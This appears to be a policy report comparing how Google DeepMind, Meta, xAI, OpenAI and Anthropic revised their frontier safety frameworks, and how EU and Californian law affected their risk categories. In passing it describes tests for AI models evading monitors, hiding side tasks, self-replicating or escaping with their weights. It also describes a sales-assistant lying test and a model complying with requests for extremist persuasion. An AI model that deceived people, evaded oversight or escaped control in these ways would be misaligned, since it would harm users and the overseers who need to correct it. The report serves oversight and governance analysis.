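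The November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model was better at manipulating people than a baseline without generative AI. It was not significantly better than earlier models, and it stayed below the alert threshold.

### Can anyone measure this harm?

Flynn and colleagues explained that the new level built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. They did not claim that any model was close to reaching it. Google DeepMind seems to have set the level because it could begin testing for it, and could refine both the level and the tests later.

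A researcher who defended OpenAI's decision in Fortune had argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. King largely agrees, calling such testing "inherently difficult" because it involves subtle changes in how people think and act, which vary with topic, culture and context. She also warns that behaviour in a controlled study may not predict behaviour outside it. The researchers have not yet studied speech, video, images or models that act as agents, and they are still working out how to study deeply held beliefs ethically.

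The experiments address about half of the objection. If a model in a test persuades 5 in 100 people to make an investment that would lose them £1,000 each, then at that rate a fraudster who used it on 1,000 people would cause £50,000 in losses, and one who used it on ten million would cause £500 million. The experiment measures the rate of persuasion, but the severity of the harm depends mostly on how many people the model reaches, which the experiment cannot measure.

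The same gap exists for risks that every developer in this comparison takes seriously. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from weapons "highly uncertain" and does not try to quantify the harm from AI research, yet it has CCLs for both. Uncertainty about the eventual harm is therefore a good reason to call the manipulation level exploratory, but not to omit it.

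However, the CCL did not make Google's model refuse manipulative requests. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade people of harmful things, including requests about radicalisation, without any jailbreak. The latest GPT and Claude models complied with almost none of the requests on extreme topics. Google DeepMind tests manipulation on such topics separately from the research King describes, and its framework does not require manipulation safeguards for a model below the CCL.

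In early 2026, Google DeepMind, which had a manipulation threshold, had a compliant model, while OpenAI, which had dropped its threshold, had one that mostly refused. This somewhat supports OpenAI's view that rules on how its models behave can deal with persuasion. But refusals do not show how persuasive a model would be if somebody got around them, and OpenAI no longer promises to measure that.

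### How the AI research threshold lost its number

Google DeepMind has two AI research levels. It has rewritten the lower one twice.

| Version | What a model must do to reach the level |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | "Could significantly accelerate AI research" at a leading lab, for example by improving the pace of algorithmic progress "by 3X" |
| 2.0 | "Can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, so that progress is substantially faster, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020–2024 |
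| 3.0 and 3.1 | "Has been used" to accelerate AI development, so that progress is substantially faster than "historical rates" |

The change from 3X to 2x doesn't necessarily lower the bar, because the first figure measures algorithmic progress and the second measures overall progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. If algorithms improved at three times that pace, they would bring a 27-fold gain (3 × 3 × 3). With the usual tripling of computing power, the total would be 81-fold, which equals two normal years of progress under these assumptions.

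In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed both the 2x figure and the fixed baseline of 2020–2024. If progress were 1.5 times as fast in 2025 as in 2020–2024, and 1.5 times as fast again in 2026, the pace in 2026 would be 2.25 times the 2020–2024 average, which exceeds the 2x figure. With 2025 as the historical rate, the pace in 2026 would be only 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem by comparing progress with earlier years or with progress made without much help from AI.

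The removal of "can" may matter most, because under version 3.0 a model reaches the level only after it has sped up research this much, whereas under version 2.0 it only had to be able to. Google DeepMind still has an alert threshold to give earlier warning, and says it may use evidence of its own research progress to judge how close the level is.

Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company had "sharpened" its CCL definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest handling. This is a fair description of part of the change to the cyber threshold. In version 2.0, a model had to cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, compared with using the AI tools of 2024. In version 3.0, it has to provide "sufficient uplift" to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI. The new wording is clearer about which harms count, and the new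 baseline includes more of AI's contribution. But version 3.0 drops the factor of ten, which a tester could have checked. It also removes the number from the lower AI research level, without adding any reference to harm.

Google DeepMind also changed the upper AI research level. In version 2.0, a model had to automate the whole process of AI research and development to reach it. Since version 3.0, a model has had to automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI capabilities, which could mean one team or every team. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the level as automating the work of "an AI research team". If Google DeepMind meant one team, the level is easier to reach than it was in version 2.0.

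The company removed specific intervals from its testing schedule earlier. In version 1.0, it aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning and each time their effective compute grew sixfold. Effective compute is a combined measure of a model's size, data, algorithms and computing power. In version 2.0, the company intended to test its most powerful models "regularly".

The new definitions soon affected one model's assessment. Under version 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons, and at first Google DeepMind could not rule out that it had reached the CCL itself. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did better than Deep Think on one set of biology tests and about as well on a test of virology. But it did not reach the alert threshold under version 3.0, which Google DeepMind describes as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The company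 may be right that the old threshold was too sensitive, and it kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

### What version 3.1 added

The Tracked Capability Levels partly make up for this. The new level for weapons covers models that create a material risk of "significant but not severe" harm by helping people with low to medium resources. Google DeepMind assesses such a model's safeguards before release but does not require a full safety case. In a note it added to its September 2025 announcement, the company said the new levels would help it spot less extreme risks sooner.

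In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI welcomed this earlier layer of protection but objected that the company does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. A chemical attack that killed fifty people could count as either. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, by contrast, refers to thousands of deaths or serious injuries. The GovAI member also called the stealth level vague and said it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

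Google DeepMind also raised the security it recommends for its weapons, cyber and manipulation CCLs to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Its examples include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and 24-hour incident response. The company can accept a lower level if it judges that level adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Anthropic, by contrast, had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers.

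Some smaller edits also changed the strength of the commitments. In version 3.0, the company said it would accept a model that had reached a CCL if, "for example", it met certain conditions. In version 3.1, it deleted "for example", which makes the conditions requirements. Internal uses of models at the AI research levels now need approval if they are "high-risk" rather than "large scale", which adds small but dangerous projects and excludes widespread routine use. The company also now promises to review the framework at least once a year, rather than update it. Its changelog lists none of these edits individually.

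Google DeepMind's first two versions included the option of putting further development on hold if safeguards were not ready, but version 3.1 did not restore it. In version 1.0, the company said it "would" either do this or take other steps, such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, it said its response "may" include a hold. Since version 3.0, inadequate safeguards against misuse can block an external release, but the company can continue developing the model if it considers the weights secure enough.

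The new governance section is also less informative than what it replaced. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three councils, including its AGI Safety Council, that could review and approve its response to an alert. In version 3.1, it says it has clearly allocated responsibilities and has escalation procedures, but it does not name any council or other body. The GovAI commentary points out that readers cannot tell who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

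## Meta's renamed framework and xAI's unexplained revisions

Meta and xAI published their first frameworks a week apart in February 2025, and both had changed them substantially by the middle of 2026. Meta added loss of control to its list of risks, made dozens of new commitments, and listed its main changes in a changelog. One listed change replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models. Meta made one earlier change without comment, narrowing the scope of its first framework a few weeks after publishing it. xAI dropped the number it had used to judge loss of control, and has never publicly explained any of its revisions.

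### Meta's first framework

Meta started from the outcomes it wanted to prevent. For each one, it described threat scenarios, which are ways someone could use a model to cause the outcome, and then tested whether its model made any of those scenarios possible. Meta (2025) listed six outcomes, three involving cyberattacks and three involving chemical or biological weapons.

One of the cyber outcomes was fraud on a huge scale, including "pig butchering", in which scammers befriend their victims over a long period before taking their money. OpenAI had mentioned scams as a reason for tracking persuasion, a category it dropped two months later. Meta's criteria for choosing risks were very similar to OpenAI's, and both required the outcome to be "net new". But Meta required only "large scale, devastating" harm, while OpenAI put figures on the deaths and damage. This may be why fraud met Meta's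 criteria but not OpenAI's.

To meet Meta's threshold for cyberattacks, a model had to break into a company network protected by the best available security, without human help, and for much less than criminals charge for the same service. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the cyber thresholds "very high" and Meta's commitments very general.

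### Two words deleted in March 2025

Meta's framework originally covered its forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file with one that omitted "match or" but was still labelled version 1.1, as Zhu found by comparing the two. The framework no longer covered a Meta model that only matched the best existing model.

Suppose a rival has a model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen but reliably refuses to, and Meta then trains an equally capable model. The original text required Meta to assess its model for this danger before release, but the replacement did not, even though Meta said in the same document that it intended to keep releasing models openly. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it to stop refusing, and the developer cannot take the weights back. An open model can therefore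 be more dangerous than an equally capable closed one. The narrower scope also meant that Meta would never have to apply the framework if it stayed slightly behind its rivals.

Meta may have been correcting an inconsistency, since the original file's glossary already defined frontier AI as models that "exceed" the most advanced ones. But Meta could also have resolved the inconsistency by changing the glossary.

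Zhu counts one other change in the replacement file as material. Meta had promised not to release a model that gave significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome", and it replaced that phrase with "a threat scenario". The change probably made the rule stricter, because a model can help with one stage of an attack without making the whole catastrophe achievable.

In its 2026 changelog, Meta lists the February 2025 version but not the March version that replaced it. Meta also describes the old definition as covering models that "exceed" the most advanced ones, so readers would not learn that the framework once covered models that only matched them.

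The new definition mostly closes the gap. It covers models likely to be more capable in any of the framework's risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also covers models at least as advanced as one Meta has already found could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, and models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

### The risks in version 2

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is dated 7 April 2026, the day before Meta released a new model, Muse Spark (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

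| Risk | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on networks | Fully automated break-in to a company network with best-practice security | Much cheaper or easier attacks that cause mass casualties or significant financial loss, on networks with typical security |
| Unknown software flaws | Automated discovery and use of critical flaws before defenders can patch them | Automated discovery and use of critical flaws, with mass casualties or significant financial loss |
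| Fraud | Scams that cause widespread economic damage | Scams and extortion that cause mass casualties or significant financial loss |
| Known weapons | Medium-impact biological and chemical weapons for less skilled people; high-impact biological weapons for experts | The same, plus high-impact chemical weapons for experts |
| Novel biological weapons | Covered | Covered |
| Loss of control | Not covered | Covered |
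| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Not covered | Under study, without a threshold |
| Physical autonomy | Not covered | Under study, without a threshold |

Meta made the network threshold easier to reach by assuming typical security instead of the best. It also now counts an outcome as net new if people could not bring it about without general-purpose AI, so Meta cannot dismiss a danger on the grounds that an earlier chatbot already made it possible. OpenAI's 2021 baseline has the same purpose.

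Meta uses "physical autonomy" to mean a model's control of machines such as drones or power grids, a risk that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not list separately. Like OpenAI, Meta says it has not set a threshold for nuclear weapons because the main obstacle is getting the materials.

Loss of control is the most important addition. Meta defines it as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could have significant effects on the world, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Meta asks whether a model could defeat either of two things that keep AI under control today, testing before deployment and monitoring in use. It does not try to predict the disasters that might follow.

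Meta tests for this in two stages. A model reaches a checkpoint if, for example, it can reliably do software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, or can carry out a hidden side task without doing noticeably worse on its main task. Leading models probably reach the first of these checkpoints already, since OpenAI's research agents were completing some four-to-eight-hour tasks in 2026. A model that reaches any checkpoint then takes harder tests, which might require it to do the work of a senior research engineer or evade a monitoring system.

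AI self-improvement belongs to this category too, because research could speed up until new capabilities appear faster than Meta can test for them. Like Google DeepMind, Meta refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but it also suggests a way to measure this. Within 18 months, models would have to reach the top of at least two new benchmarks in each of several fields, such as mathematics and scientific knowledge, and do so within six months of each benchmark's publication. Outsiders could check this from public results, but the measure depends on how hard the benchmarks are, so a run of easy ones could look like an acceleration.

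Meta's thresholds still don't cover self-replication. Meta mentions it, along with a model escaping with its own weights, among scenarios that need more research. OpenAI demoted self-replication to a similar position, whereas Meta had not covered it before.

### What Meta newly promises

Zhu counted 81 material changes between the two labelled versions. Of these, 57 added a commitment, 13 strengthened one, and 11 weakened or removed one. Most of the new commitments concern what Meta will publish and who is responsible.

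Meta must now publish a preparedness report whenever it releases a frontier model, whether in its own products or as open weights. The report must describe the test results, safeguards, remaining risk and reasons for the release. It must also disclose problems that could make the tests misleading, such as training that leads a model to disguise its reasoning. Meta must update the report promptly if the model is later involved in a major incident, or if Meta releases the weights of a model it had kept closed. In 2025 Meta had said only that it planned to keep sharing relevant information, for example in research papers.

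Meta will also assess catastrophic risk from models it uses internally and give the authorities a summary "as appropriate". It promises to publish a model spec for its frontier models, as OpenAI does, and to report how well each model follows the spec. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework anonymously.

In 2025 an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. Now the Chief AI Officer, currently Alexandr Wang, and a Director of Alignment and Risk who works under him make that decision. This makes it clearer whom to hold responsible. But the Chief AI Officer both oversees the safety process and runs Meta's AI work, and Meta gives nobody outside his chain of command explicit power to veto a release on safety grounds. The board has only a general duty of oversight.

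Meta also gives some example thresholds, which few developers do. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it High and completes harder tests before deploying it. For biology, Meta wants a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous test questions, and at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around its refusals.

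The 40% figure is low. If testers used such tricks to ask a model 100 dangerous questions, the model could give unsafe answers to 60 and still pass. Meta calls this threshold illustrative, says it may raise the figure for riskier models, and can add other safeguards. Readers can at least see Meta's number and object to it, whereas OpenAI published Astra's refusal rate without saying what rate it had required.

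### From "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

The table compares what Meta's three risk levels meant in each version.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: "Stop development" | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: "Develop with Mitigations" |
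| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario: "Do not release" | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help: "Release" | The model could not substantially contribute: "Deploy" |

In the first version, Meta wrote "Do not release" for the High level, but beside it wrote that it would reduce the risk to moderate, and it allowed the release of moderate-risk models. The Effective Altruism Forum commentary therefore interpreted the rule as a duty to mitigate the risk before release. If that interpretation is right, the new label mostly states the exception openly. 9to5Mac reported when the first version came out that Meta considered both high-risk and critical-risk systems too risky to release, and by that account the new label looks like a reversal.

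Meta did, however, weaken its rule on releasing High models externally. Elsewhere in the 2025 text, it said without exception that it would not do so. It now says it will not do so "unless we have strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attacks, and Meta itself judges that evidence. Zhu counts the change as a weakening but notes that it also partly strengthens the rule.

The effect depends on how Meta releases the model. If Meta keeps a High model on its own servers, it can filter requests and block suspicious users, so it may be able to show that the risk is moderate. If it publishes the weights, it has to consider attackers who train the model further, and refusals alone would be unlikely to survive that training. A company that followed this rule strictly would rarely publish the weights of a High model. Meta has also dropped its statement that it intended to keep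 releasing models openly, and now says it shares weights when the framework's processes allow.

The change at the Critical level is larger. In 2025 Meta promised to pause development while it investigated, to limit access to a small number of experts, and not to resume until it had found adequate safeguards. Under version 2, it can continue developing the model if the safeguards are good enough. The threshold table requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", which it doesn't define, while the text below it requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. Under the stricter requirement, Meta would still have to stop work on a model whose safeguards were not ready, but it could cite the looser one to continue.

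On the other hand, a model can now become Critical more easily. In 2025 it had to be essential to a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without it. Since April 2026, further development of the model has only had to be a material factor. Suppose a half-trained model, if stolen, could help a skilled group make a nerve agent in two months instead of a year. The group could have made the agent without the model, so the model would not have been Critical in 2025, but it might be now.

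The old rule also had an unusual procedure for lowering a model's risk level. If a model made a threat scenario possible, Meta would look for other obstacles to the catastrophe. For example, it might find that a group could now produce a pathogen but still not spread it. Meta would then add spreading the pathogen to the framework as a new scenario and could move the model down to High. The threshold table in version 2 no longer includes this procedure.

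### xAI's four revisions

xAI published two drafts in February 2025 and full versions in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. Zhu looked for a changelog, a post or any other statement about each revision and found none.

The February drafts and the August version covered two broad risks, malicious use (such as people using a model to make biological weapons) and loss of control. The table shows how many material changes Zhu found in each version compared with the one before.

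| Version | Risks | Weaker or removed | Stronger | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, 20 February 2025 | Malicious use and loss of control | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 August 2025 | Malicious use and loss of control | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 30 December 2025 | Apparently the same two | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 June 2026 | "Each identified systemic risk" | 24 | 10 | 10 |

In August 2025, xAI weakened a commitment to have outsiders try to break its safeguards. OpenAI had loosened its own promises about outside testing four months earlier. xAI then replaced the August file within days, without giving it a new version label. The original file listed AISI, an abbreviation that government AI institutes use, among the organisations that had worked with xAI to identify topics for its biological weapons filter. The new file omitted AISI. Zhu did not count the edit as material, but a government institute's involvement would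 have given readers reason to trust the filter more. xAI did not say whether the original statement had been wrong.

The December version changed little apart from the title. In the June revision, the largest of the four, xAI adopted "systemic risk", a term from European law.

### What the MASK number measured

In December 2025, xAI still had a numerical criterion for loss of control. It would deploy a model only if the model's "dishonesty rate" on a test called MASK was below 50%.

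MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it appears to believe. Suppose that when asked neutrally, a model says a drug can cause liver damage. The tester then has it play a sales assistant for the manufacturer, and a customer asks whether the drug is safe for the liver. If the model says yes, the answer counts as dishonest because it contradicts the model's belief. The same answer would be a mistake rather than a lie if the model had believed the drug was harmless.

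It is useful to know how often a model is dishonest, because a model that readily says things it believes to be false is harder to oversee. xAI had also fixed the threshold in advance, so anyone could see that a model had failed if it was dishonest in, say, 55 of 100 cases.

But the number was weak evidence of whether people could lose control of a model. It did not measure whether the model had aims of its own, or whether it could copy itself, disable a monitor or hide sabotage, which are abilities that other developers test for. The sales assistant lies because its instructions push it to, so a very obedient model could fail the test and one that openly refused to be shut down could pass. A model that recognised the test might also behave more honestly than usual.

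The limit was lax. A model that was dishonest in 49 of 100 cases would have passed, and there is no obvious reason why the danger should begin at one in two. The rate also gives the same weight to a lie about a drug's side effects and a lie to the engineers responsible for the model's safety.

xAI seems to have recognised that one test was not enough, because in December it said it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. By June it had instead replaced the MASK criterion with a qualitative one. It now decides whether each systemic risk, and all of them together, are "acceptable", allowing for a margin of security.

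The new criterion is broader, and xAI could apply it more strictly, but outsiders cannot tell which result would stop a release. Under the December text, xAI could not deploy a model with a dishonesty rate of 60%, but under the June text it could if it judged the risk acceptable. Stelling and colleagues had criticised developers in 2025 for using words such as "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Zhu counts the change as a weakening. xAI could have kept the numerical limit as a minimum requirement and added the broader assessment.

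Meta adopted the same test, MASK, almost three months before xAI dropped its numerical limit. Meta's example criteria for loss of control include a score of "at least 40% on MASK". If this is the share of cases in which a model does not lie, Meta would accept a dishonesty rate of up to 60%, which is looser than xAI's old limit. But Meta applies this threshold only to models that have reached certain checkpoints, and combines it with capability tests and a separate test for misaligned behaviour in agents, so a low threshold does less harm than it would alone.

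### One changelog and none

Both companies weakened an important rule in 2026. Meta quoted the old and new wording of its release rule in the changelog, so readers could find the change quickly. xAI dropped its MASK limit, which readers could discover only by comparing the new text with a copy of the December text.

Meta's changelog is far from complete. It does not mention that the network threshold now assumes typical security, or that Meta removed the old way of moving a model down from Critical. The first change is an improvement, so Meta was not leaving out only bad news. Like xAI, Meta also said nothing about its changes when it replaced its file in March 2025. In version 2, however, Meta promises to publish a justification whenever it updates the framework, so it would break its own rules if it again deleted two words from the scope without saying so.

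## What European and Californian law did to the categories

Meta promises to justify every update, which California has required of large AI developers since 1 January 2026. The European Union has similar rules for companies that signed its code of practice, and the code names four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI and Anthropic each responded by writing a separate document for regulators. OpenAI's document again covers manipulation and nuclear weapons, though it sets no threshold for either, and Anthropic's again covers cyberattacks.

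### The four risks in the European code

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced general-purpose models on the European market. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished a few weeks earlier, sets out one way to meet them. The Code is voluntary, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter. A developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

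A signatory to the Safety and Security chapter must write a framework, follow it and keep it up to date. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that the signatory must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The signatory must also look for other dangers to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society. For each risk it finds, it must develop scenarios of how the harm could happen in the real world (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025).

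The Code gives developers less choice over which risk categories they cover. OpenAI could drop persuasion in April 2025 because it judged the risk by five conditions of its own. A signatory to the Code must assess the risk of manipulation, though it may still conclude that its model's risk is acceptable.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the Code also requires signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" of acceptable risk for each risk they identify, and to explain how these guide their decisions. Signatories then decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether the risks are acceptable (*Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025). Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, so two signatories could set very different limits for the same danger.

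OpenAI and Anthropic announced in July 2025 that they would sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and both did, as did Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties. Its April 2026 framework has no category for manipulation, although it covers large-scale scams.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

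California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. A year earlier the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The California State Assembly's analysis for legislators, *SB 53*, calls the new law a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

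Under California's law, a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework (Mayer Brown, 2025) if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, its mitigations and its protection of unreleased weights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

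SB 53 has no list of categories like the European one, but its definition of catastrophic risk works in much the same way. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
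- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

California's definition includes nuclear weapons but not manipulation in general. It covers a small part of manipulation as theft, which includes "theft by false pretense" in the California State Assembly text. If a model ran an investment scam by itself and took $2 billion from its victims, the loss could count as a catastrophe. If it persuaded ten million people to change their votes, nobody would have died or lost property, so the law would not require its developer to plan for this.

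The law also leaves out harm from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't use this exclusion for its chatbot's advice on nerve agents just because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

### Duties when a framework changes

Both regimes require a developer to review its framework at least once a year. According to Zhu's summary of the Code, the developer must add a changelog to every update explaining how and why the framework changed, and must send the update to the AI Office, the EU body in charge, within five business days. In California, a developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days.

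Suppose Alder, the invented developer whose threshold was five break-ins out of twenty, raises that threshold to ten on Monday 1 March. It has until 8 March to send the AI Office its new framework and changelog, and until 31 March to publish the framework and its reasons for the change under California law. Neither the AI Office nor California has to approve the change first. If Alder's latest model managed seven break-ins, Alder could release it on 2 March.

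SB 53 does not define a material modification, so Alder also has to judge whether the change needs a justification. Doubling a pass mark surely does. The answer is less clear for a change such as Google DeepMind's removal of "e.g. 2x" from its AI research threshold, because the company could say the figure was only an example.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI described the document as aimed at specific legal obligations. In California, it serves as OpenAI's official framework. In Europe, it is a public summary of a framework OpenAI keeps for the Code, so the AI Office may have details that the public doesn't.

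| Risk | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked Category with High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers, of which the upper two closely follow High and Critical |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked Category with High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers, of which the upper two closely follow High and Critical |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category without a threshold | Covered, but neither upper tier applies to them |
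| Manipulation | Not covered | Covered, but with no tier defined |
| Loss of control | Partly covered by Research Categories | Three tiers, exploratory except for self-improvement |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked Category with High and Critical thresholds | Part of loss of control |

Manipulation returns in this document as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI put it in the chapter on risk tiers and refers to "this risk tier", but doesn't describe a capability level for it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory because the field is so new, and argues that monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than testing before release.

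This argument differs from OpenAI's in 2025, when it cited its definition of severe harm to exclude persuasion. The Frontier Governance Framework includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in one incident. The 2025 bar for damage was hundreds of billions of dollars, at least a hundred times higher. Severity is therefore a much weaker reason for leaving manipulation without a threshold in this framework.

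The argument for monitoring has some merit, because an influence operation needs many accounts and many messages over weeks, and OpenAI can look for such patterns once people are using the model. But monitoring only shows what users have already tried, and a developer may want to know how persuasive a model is before releasing it. Google DeepMind's nine studies show that a company can measure at least part of this in advance. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. OpenAI would have trouble showing that monitoring alone rules it out.

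Capability tiers can be written for manipulation. METR (2025) is an example framework, modelled on the Code, that includes tiers and mitigations for all four risks. OpenAI's lack of a manipulation tier also seems to conflict with the Code's call for a measurable threshold for each identified risk, unless OpenAI has given the AI Office an unpublished threshold.

Nuclear and radiological weapons return in much the same way. OpenAI repeats its reasons from 2025 and promises to keep researching the threat. The lowest tier for weapons would cover a model that gave minor help to nuclear experts, but no tier would cover one that gave them a great deal of help, because the two higher tiers include only biological and chemical threats.

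### Tiers without a fixed response

The two OpenAI documents differ even more in what happens after a model reaches a level. The Preparedness Framework requires a set response at High and at Critical, but the Frontier Governance Framework attaches none to its tiers. Under the governance framework, OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" on whether a model has reached a threshold. It then reviews the tiers and allows for safety margins in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

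Astra's cyber capability would have put it in the top tier, since that tier's wording is nearly the same as Critical's. In August 2026, critics used the Preparedness Framework's rule about halting development to criticize OpenAI. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such rule. It mainly covers models OpenAI has already released outside the company, and it covers internal uses only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI does write that it "may" approve continued development when the risk is acceptable, which implies that further development depends on acceptable risk, but it does not promise to stop.

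The new document's rules for a model as persuasive as the "country-wide change agent" of 2023 fall between those of the two versions of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would have to consider manipulation, and it would hold the model back if it found the risk unacceptable. But it has not promised to test for persuasion before release, so it might not learn how persuasive the model is until afterward.

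Some duties in the new document are stricter than those in the old one. OpenAI must decide at least every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. If it finds that it has not followed the Code, it must write a plan to correct this. It must also publish a changelog with its reasons within 30 days of a material update, whereas the changelog for version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was voluntary.

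### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its document earlier, on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. In its announcement, Anthropic listed cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and sabotage and loss of control, but did not mention manipulation. The omission fits a document written for a Californian deadline, although Anthropic had said five months earlier that it intended to sign the European Code.

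Anthropic has revised the document three times. The table summarises the changelog in the latest version.

| Version | Date | Changes Anthropic lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | First version |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised tiers in "all four systemic risk categories"; "nascent" tiers for harmful manipulation |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised tier for automated research and threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
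| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Tier for automated research aligned with version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy |

Anthropic went further than OpenAI on manipulation by setting tiers, though only early-stage ones. By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2 from its publication portal, so outsiders cannot trace how the tiers developed. The changelog shows that Anthropic revised them in March 2026, but readers cannot check whether it made them stricter or looser.

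It is unclear whether manipulation was already a category in December 2025. The phrase "all four systemic risk categories" could mean that the first version had the category and lacked only the tiers, or that Anthropic was counting a category it had just added. On a page updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes the December framework as covering manipulation but doesn't say when the coverage began. The original text would settle the question. California law requires developers to publish a modified framework, but Mayer Brown's summary mentions no duty to keep the earlier version available.

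Cyberattacks are the clearest case of a risk that is more prominent in the legal compliance framework than in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework has a cyber category with tiers, whereas version 3 of the policy has no cyber threshold. The framework also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, while the policy's current thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. The framework's changelog mentions a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear weapons.

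Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy on 8 July 2026, and 16 days later changed its legal compliance framework to match. The law required Anthropic to have a threshold and to explain the change, but it did not stop the company from making the threshold harder to reach.

### Did the law restore the dropped risks?

The case that the law changed the categories is strongest for manipulation. OpenAI had removed the category and Anthropic had never had one, but both now name it in documents they wrote to satisfy regulators. The European Code is the likely reason, because SB 53 doesn't require them to. The Code may also have influenced Google DeepMind, which added its manipulation level two months after the Code appeared, but the company attributed the addition to its own research.

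A risk is also harder to remove from a compliance document than from a voluntary one. In 2025, OpenAI was able to drop persuasion from its voluntary framework by publishing a new version. If it now removed manipulation from the Frontier Governance Framework, it would have to tell the AI Office how and why, and it would stop assessing a risk that the Code requires it to assess.

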